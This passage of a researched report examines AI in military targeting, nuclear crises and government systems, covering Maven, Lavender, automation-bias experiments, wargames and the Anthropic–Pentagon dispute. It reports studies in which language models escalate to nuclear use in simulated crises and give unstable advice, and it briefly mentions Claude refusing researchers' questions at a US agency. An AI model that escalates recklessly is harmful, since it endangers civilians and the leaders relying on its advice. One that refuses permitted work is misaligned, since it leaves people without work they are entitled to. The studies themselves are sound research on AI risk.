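Suppose that without AI the staff could have prepared only 100 targets, with the same error rate and the careful review. The expected number of wrong strikes would be 0.1. Going from 100 carefully reviewed targets to 1,000 hurried ones multiplies that number by fifty, because there are ten times as many targets and the review misses five times as large a share of the errors. The list is 99% accurate in both cases, so a commander who looked only at its accuracy would not see the increase.

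Adding reviewers helps only if they check different things. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, they will together miss one error in eight, or an average of 1.25 of the ten wrong targets. If all three read the same outdated record, the second and third may catch almost nothing that the first missed, leaving about five wrong targets undetected. At Minab, many people reviewed the target, but most of them seem to have started from the same classification.

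### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how people use AI advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, some received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their minds. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also made a difference. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the results may not hold for trained officers. But they suggest that a short introductory course on AI could make an officer trust it too much.

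A second study from 2024, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a stronger effect. Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images of enemies and civilians, then asked them to identify one and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 50% after the robot's random advice. However, nobody was really at risk, and the images were too brief for participants to be sure of what they had seen.

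Both experiments measured whether people gave up their own judgement when a machine contradicted it. In the Minab case, according to Bloomberg's sources, staff expected a warning and apparently took its absence as reassurance. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and neither experiment tested it. It may be harder to prevent, because a reviewer has nothing to question when no warning appears.

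Automated air defence caused similar trouble before machine learning came into use. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado jet on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in all. Patriot's software, which used fixed rules, classified the Tornado as a hostile missile, and the aircraft's identification signal was apparently not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust it.

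A Patriot crew has to decide quickly, because a real missile might kill them first. But the planners of the Minab strike were attacking a building that had stood in the same place for years, and commanders chose the pace of the opening assault, so they could have left one doubtful building for the next day. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions.

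### Lavender

The error at Minab concerned a place, but software can also help decide whether a person is a fighter, which is harder to check from a photograph. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. The software learned from data about known members, then looked for similar features in other people, such as frequent changes of phone.

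According to the officers, Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and found that about 90% had been marked correctly. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The strikes were frequently on the target's home at night. The officers said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

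If those figures are right, a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The 3,700 is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed because of software errors, since the army did not attack everyone on the list and officers could have rejected some names. It also doesn't include relatives and neighbours who were in the building with a correctly marked person.

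The Israeli military disputes most of this. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The six officers gave detailed and broadly consistent accounts, but they are anonymous, and no independent body has publicly tested the software or examined the strike records.

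A person wrongly marked as a militant may not find out until the strike, and so may have no chance to appeal beforehand, as a welfare claimant can after receiving a letter.

### Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 the casualty monitor Airwars and the news site The Intercept compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's object-recognition software arrived. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates its arrival to December 2017, based on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars has collected local reports of strikes since 2007. The counts below come from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

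| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 extra deaths reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but that difference could easily be chance.

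The rules changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, commanders could then attack anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to threaten the United States. Lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths from each. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 American air operations that also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes.

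About nine months of the "before" period fell under the looser rules, so comparing only those months with the period after Maven's arrival would be more informative. The casualty counts are also uncertain. The two minimums in the table total 104 deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, gives a low estimate of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. That page includes only better-supported incidents, so the new analysis probably includes weaker reports.

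The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes in Somalia used Maven, so the analysis cannot show that Maven increased civilian deaths, and its figures do not support the claim that Maven reduced them. Bot Mutiny reports that The Intercept acknowledges both the other causes and the secrecy.

One strike in Syria has a clearer link to the software. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. Maven's detection was correct, but someone still had to judge who was in the vehicle while most surveillance was trained on al-Baghdadi's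 compound.

### After a wrongful strike

An army that has killed civilians by mistake can investigate, admit responsibility, pay the families, punish those at fault and change its practice. Each step usually depends on the one before it, so most cases end before reaching the later steps.

Militaries never admit many of their targeting errors. On its archived Somalia page, Airwars estimates that American forces killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while the military has confirmed five deaths. The gap varies between campaigns. Airwars found that the United States had conceded 3% of the lowest estimate of civilian harm in the battle for Deir Ezzor, in Syria, but over a third of the alleged casualties in Mosul, in Iraq. Airwars may count some deaths that other forces caused, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The military twice rejected reports about a strike in Syria on 18 March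 and reopened the case only after widespread press attention.

A case can also end because the evidence does not meet the standard of proof. In 2026 the US Africa Command closed an assessment of 10 to 12 deaths near Jamaame, Somalia, because the evidence did not show that American strikes had more likely than not caused them. Ground fighting was also taking place there at the time. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* reports that the command did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses.

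The military can admit to killing civilians without compensating their families. In April 2018 an American drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. Analysts had watched their pickup on live video and mistaken the two for a man. A military inquiry admitted that a woman and child had died but found that staff had followed standard procedures. Seven relatives said they had received neither compensation nor an apology, according to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023). It is unknown whether the Pentagon's Maven AI system played any part in the strike.

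Congress has let the Pentagon spend up to US$3 million a year on voluntary payments to victims, yet the Pentagon's report for 2020 listed none. The amounts vary widely. After American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military offered about US$6,000 for each death. In 1996, after Iran had sued at the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed to pay the families of 248 Iranians who died when an American warship shot down an airliner in 1988. The families were to receive US$61.8 million, or about US$249,000 for each death. In November 2026 an Iranian vice-president said Iran was pursuing legal action over Minab, in the United States and four European countries.

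Prosecutions are rare. The military disciplined 16 people over Kunduz but brought no criminal charges. It disciplined nobody for a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, including seven children. Prosecutors generally need proof that someone intended the harm or was criminally reckless. When a mistake is spread across a database, a software company and several reviewers, there may be nobody who knew enough to be guilty. The UN mission's finding of recklessness at Minab matters because recklessness can be grounds for prosecution, though no court has tested the finding.

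AI can make it harder to reconstruct what happened in a strike. In February 2024, an American strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. The US military had used Maven to help choose targets that night, and it later sent his family a letter of condolence. But it could not say whether it had used AI in the strike that killed him, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*. Without a record of whether AI was used, investigators cannot find out whether a software fault contributed to his death and might kill someone else.

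Changes in practice after a strike can save future victims, but they may not last. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and created a centre to support it. Military Times reports that Hegseth cut the centre's staff by about 90% in February 2026. Palantir's new checks in Maven also followed a strike, and their value will depend on whether staff have time to examine what the software flags.

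### Could better targeting save civilians?

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it reduces mistakes. A program can compare every site on a target list with current maps and recent images, which no human team could do in a few days. It can also suggest a smaller weapon or a time to strike when the street is empty, and it does not get tired or frightened. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. Refusing a system that does protect civilians would also lead to irreversible deaths.

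There is little public evidence that AI targeting software is accurate. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, and recounted by Military Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. An experimental Air Force program in 2021 was right about 25% of the time but gave a confidence level of 90%. The software has probably improved since then, but better scores at recognising objects such as trucks would not show that it had become better at detecting that a barracks is now a school.

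Researchers would need a record of which strikes used AI and for what, and casualty counts from someone other than the attacking force. They would have to compare strikes made under the same rules, against similar targets and with similar weapons. Counting only acknowledged deaths would not work, because a faulty system will seem accurate if damage assessors mistake dead civilians for fighters.

The comparison should cover total deaths as well as deaths per strike. If an army makes 100 strikes and 10% of them wrongly kill civilians, it makes ten such mistakes. AI might halve the rate to 5%, but if the army then made 300 strikes, it would make 15. More strikes might save lives by shortening the war, but that claim also needs evidence.

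An army could do some of the testing without firing at anyone. It could compare reviewers with and without the software, as a benefits office could with its caseworkers. The reviewers would check old target lists whose errors later came to light, with varying amounts of time. Minab could be one of the test cases if the Pentagon releases what its reviewers saw.

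## Could AI push a crisis into a war that cannot be stopped?

The mistaken strike on the school in Minab happened after war had begun, but a mistake during a stand-off can start a war or turn a limited war into a nuclear one. Strategists call a rise in the scale or violence of a conflict *escalation*. Escalation is hard to reverse because both governments have to stop, and each may see the other's restraint as weakness or a trick.

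AI could help turn a crisis into a war in three ways. Warning software could report an attack that isn't happening, an AI adviser could recommend force too readily, or opposing sides' automated weapons could react to each other before leaders can intervene. Nobody has documented a war that AI started in any of these ways, so the evidence comes from near misses, financial markets and simulated crises.

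### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. American missiles would take about half an hour to arrive. Relations between the two countries were very bad, partly because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

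Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would open a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Ground radar, which can detect missiles only once they rise above the horizon, then found nothing. The satellite system, which did not use machine learning, had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

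It is uncertain how close this came to war. Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have waited for the radar. But because he doubted the false warning, he did not report it to them as a confirmed attack while better evidence was on its way. A program that sent every high-confidence warning straight to the country's leaders would have removed the delay his doubt created.

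Leaders can reverse most of their early responses to a false warning. They can lower the alert level and call bombers back, although the other side may already have reacted to the alert. They can't reverse a ballistic missile launch because, as far as is publicly known, neither the United States nor Russia can recall its own nuclear missiles or destroy them in flight.

### When machines react to machines

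Suppose two rival navies program their drones to return fire. A faulty sensor makes one drone shoot, a drone on the other side shoots back, and dozens more join in within seconds. Every drone has fired as programmed, but neither government has chosen to fight. The first shot that kills someone is the irreversible step. After that, each government can switch off its own drones but cannot make the other side do the same.

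Something similar happened on American financial markets in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to a report by US market regulators that September, an investment firm's program began to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about US$4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading was heavier, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This made trading look heavier, so the firm's program sold faster still. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. Prosecutors later also blamed a trader in London who had placed fake orders, and economists disagree about how much each factor mattered.

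The exchange's computers then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Neither of these corrections would be available in a war. No authority can pause the weapons of two hostile states the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, and a government that pauses alone may fear losing its forces. Nor can anyone cancel the sinking of a ship, as an exchange can cancel a trade. But leaders would usually have some time to step in, because ships and aircraft usually need minutes or hours to get into position, while trading programs react in thousandths of a second. Cyberattacks may leave leaders much less time.

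### Language models in simulated crises

A leader can ignore bad advice from an AI, so the advice does no irreversible harm until someone acts on it. The irreversible step is the first deadly attack, especially the first use of a nuclear weapon. A public threat is also hard to withdraw, because the leader who made it may look weak for backing down.

Researchers have tested what language models would recommend by putting them into wargames, which are simulated conflicts with fixed rules. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models. In each game, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three opening situations (calm, an invasion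 and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 games. The escalation score counted −2 for a peaceful step, 4 for posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack.

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a clear fall in its escalation score during the games. In the calm scenario, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in 0.2% of its actions in the calm scenario, an average of 1.2 times per game, because each game contained hundreds of actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions.

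Better instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the calm scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut it by 48%. With the de-escalation instruction, it used no nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But if fewer than 50 words can reduce escalation this much, a careless or aggressive instruction might increase it. They also didn't measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims.

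*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of these studies that compared models with people. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played a two-move game about a confrontation between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Three GPT models then simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine.

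This study's results were mixed, though later papers sometimes cite it as proof that language models are more aggressive than experts. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon pick targets. The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Whether the instructions described the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

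### Payne's nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced what they would do. They then chose their actions simultaneously, and these could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions were scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

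The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself, in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | "Tactical use" (450 or more) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

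At least one side reached the "tactical use" level in 95% of games. This figure may slightly overstate actual use, because two of the actions above 450 are only threats to attack cities. Three appearances ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and GPT-5.2 reached it in the other two through a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight actions that made concessions to the opponent.

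GPT-5.2 would have looked much safer if it had been tested only in games without a deadline. In those games, it reached the tactical level in 17% of its appearances and never won against another model. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its games.

### What the games can show

The rules of Payne's games rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. Some instructions also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. One scenario included the line "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and another "all options must be considered". Under these rules and instructions, a model that used nuclear weapons may just have been following a good strategy for winning the game.

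However, the rules did not force anyone to use them. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about protecting alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory. The games show that these models can escalate under pressure, but not how often they would in a real crisis. Nothing real was at stake for the models, and Payne suggests they may lack the fear that has helped restrain human leaders. The experts in the Taiwan game were not in danger either, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

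His models also acted as leaders, whereas armed forces are more likely to use AI models as advisers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as advisers. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and wording. They asked each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear use more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

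The adviser study looks much more reassuring than Payne's games, but its percentages refer to single answers and his to whole games. Suppose an adviser has a 2% chance of recommending nuclear use each time someone asks, and a crisis lasts 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation is:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

That could explain part of the gap. The rest might come from the adviser's role, the lack of an opponent or the different instructions. Nobody has yet run the same crisis with the same model in both roles.

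The advice was also unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave models the same nine rounds of a scripted crisis and asked for advice on the tenth. Some models recommended a nuclear launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

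None of these experiments measured whether a real leader would follow the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet the advice did not change how much money they gave to charity. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. What a model chooses by itself may therefore poorly predict its effect on the person it advises. But deciding on a donation is very different from deciding on a nuclear strike, and people often did defer to the machine in the automation-bias experiments with simulated drones.

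### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by the United States and China. A month later, the US Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, over the objections of several nuclear-armed states.

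By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would keep control, according to Jensen and colleagues. Israel and North Korea are not on their list.

Some of these promises cover more than others. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement mentions only the decision itself. A government could keep to it while letting software judge whether an attack was under way, which was Petrov's job in 1983, or letting a language model draw up the president's options. The president would still decide, but might be acting on a false warning or choosing from a list that left out the most peaceful option.

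States also find it very hard to check whether others are keeping their promises. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count warheads, but neither can see what a program does inside a secret command centre. States have good reason to refuse inspection, because an enemy who understood the system might be able to disable it. A government could also change the software after inspectors left. Even an inspector who watched an officer approve every step could not be sure that the officer had judged the evidence independently. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, and outsiders still know little about how much it leaves to people.

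### The pressure to go faster

If neither side can verify the other's promise to wait for human approval, both have a reason to automate. A commander who waits two minutes for approval may lose ships to an enemy who doesn't wait. Both countries would be safer if both kept the delay, but each may fear being the only one to do so. Automation can also seem useful for making threats. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because leaders have less power to back down. But if the threat fails or the system makes a mistake, the same loss of control makes war harder to stop.

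Rivalry affects the rules for AI as well as the weapons. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments and companies use the fear of losing an AI race to justify abandoning safety rules, even though any lead they gained would be brief. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His argument weakens the case for giving up a lasting safeguard to get ahead, but it is legal and political and offers no evidence about military crises, and a lead of a few months could still matter in a war. An agreement that bound both sides could relieve the pressure, but states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty.

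### Could AI give leaders more time?

AI could also make war less likely. A program that compared satellite images with radar, weather and the position of the sun might have identified the false missile warning of 1983 as reflected sunlight within seconds. Software could detect troops and fuel moving days before an attack and give diplomats time to act. If analysis now takes ten of the thirty minutes before a missile lands, a program that did it in two would give leaders eight more minutes to think.

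Better warning would not remove the need for doubt, however, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a real attack in any year, and a warning system that would always detect one also gives an average of one false alarm a year. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would then be real. If AI cut false alarms to one every ten years, the real share would rise to:

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 0.01

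About 99 alarms in 100 would still be false. Having far fewer occasions for a disastrous mistake would be a large benefit. But an officer who had seen only one false alarm in ten years might be much more willing to believe the next one.

The extra minutes would also help only if leaders used them to think. A military could instead use faster analysis to prepare a launch sooner, and its rival might then feel obliged to speed up too. Elbaum and Panter, who support using language models in this field, acknowledge that speed can be a weakness in a crisis, when leaders may need to slow events down.

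A government can gain far more time without AI if its weapons would survive an attack. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea does not have to launch on a warning. It can wait to see whether anything explodes, and if nothing does, it will know the alarm was false.

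## Why is a harmful system hard to withdraw?

Officials who doubt a welfare program or an intelligence system often keep using it, even though they may have years to act, rather than the minutes a leader has when doubting a missile warning. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the risk of waiting to see a technology's effects, a problem known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harmful effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

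The dilemma does not fit every case. Australian officials had evidence of Robodebt's faults before the full scheme began, so ignorance doesn't explain why it ran for four years. Governments can also change a technology late, as they did when they removed lead from petrol decades after drivers came to depend on it. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that will be easy to correct, because nobody can foresee all their effects.

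### What ties an agency to a system

Lock-in often starts with staff cuts. An agency that automates a task usually saves money by employing fewer people to do it. Experienced staff leave, the manuals go out of date, and recruits never learn to decide a case without the software. To withdraw the software, the agency would have to hire and train people while still running it.

Data formats and contracts can also make it hard to leave a supplier. In 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that the New York police wanted to replace Palantir's software with their own. The police could keep their raw data, but they also wanted the analysis officers had produced with the software, in a format their new system could read. Palantir objected that this would expose its intellectual property.

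Over time, other organisations build their own products on top of a system. If an agency's risk scores feed a payments program, a fraud unit's work list and a minister's monthly statistics, switching off the scores disrupts all three. The agency may not have a list of everyone who uses the scores.

The officials who chose a system also have reasons to defend it. In a 1976 experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to divide research money between two parts of an invented company. Some learned that the part they had funded earlier had done badly. On average, they gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while students who had inherited the same failure from someone else gave it about $9 million. The money was imaginary, but officials deciding whether to withdraw a real system may also have careers to protect.

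Secrecy adds to these problems in defence and intelligence. Outsiders cannot report faults in a classified system, and few companies have permission to build a replacement. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that American officials vetted the AI company Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work.

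### The price of waiting

Suppose withdrawing a system would prevent $10 million of harm a year and cost $30 million. The withdrawal pays for itself in three years:

30 ÷ 10 = 3

If the agency waits until its experienced staff and old records have gone, the cost might rise to $80 million. Withdrawal then takes eight years to pay for itself, which is longer than most budgets look ahead:

80 ÷ 10 = 8

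If the cost of leaving rises evenly over five years, it goes up by $10 million a year. An agency that waits all five years pays $50 million more, and people suffer another $50 million of harm in the meantime.

A finance ministry that counts only the next five years of benefits would value withdrawal at $50 million. It would approve withdrawal in the first two years, while the cost was below that, and reject it afterwards. The detection lag was just over three years in the Dutch childcare benefits affair and about 13 years with the Horizon software. After either lag, a ministry using this rule would keep the system, even though the yearly harm had not changed.

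The calculation also assumes that the agency counts harm to other people as its own loss. Wrongly accused claimants bear most of the $10 million, while the agency pays the whole cost of withdrawing the system. Unless a court or a minister makes the agency pay for the harm, it may never have a financial reason to stop using the system.

### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI software in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the software, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it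 arrived with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

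Other changes could still explain the drop in detection. The study was observational, and the centres carried out many more examinations in the second period, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Doctors using the software in those months found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. Since trials usually find that such software raises detection, the patients or the working conditions may have changed.

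The result suggests that experts can lose some skill within months, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much skill government staff would lose. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a visual skill, while casework involves weighing documents and rules. The Polish doctors also kept practising without AI on some days. Staff at a benefits office that automates every decision would get no such practice, so they could lose more skill. The office would also have no unaided decisions to measure, so it might not notice the loss until the software failed.

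Judgement may fade faster than physical skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots could still fly the plane by hand but often had trouble keeping track of their position and deciding what to do next. Most decisions in this area of government depend on mental skills like these.

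New staff may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils studying mathematics. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss, so a tool's design affects how much its users learn.

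### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can also come to depend on a supplier. The clearest recent example is the dispute between Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. The department wanted to remove Claude because the two sides disagreed about who may set limits on military AI, not because the model had caused harm. The case still shows how hard it is to remove a widely used model.

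American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the department used the model.

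In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that a private company must not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic had suggested that commanders could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, similarly argued in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that the military faces too much uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

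On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without limits. He threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Defence Department. Hegseth announced the risk label, which the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and formally issued it on 3 March under two laws.

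Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority held that this second law did not require bad intent, and that it was enough that the department reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice. The evidence included Claude's refusal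 to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin's ruling describes what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff had been using the commercial version and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

The majority's concern about unpredictability applies to any supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, one of the two judges who later formed the majority called the model "a fundamental black box". Claude's replacements are also black boxes. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in its contract terms and, according to the department, in a loss of trust.

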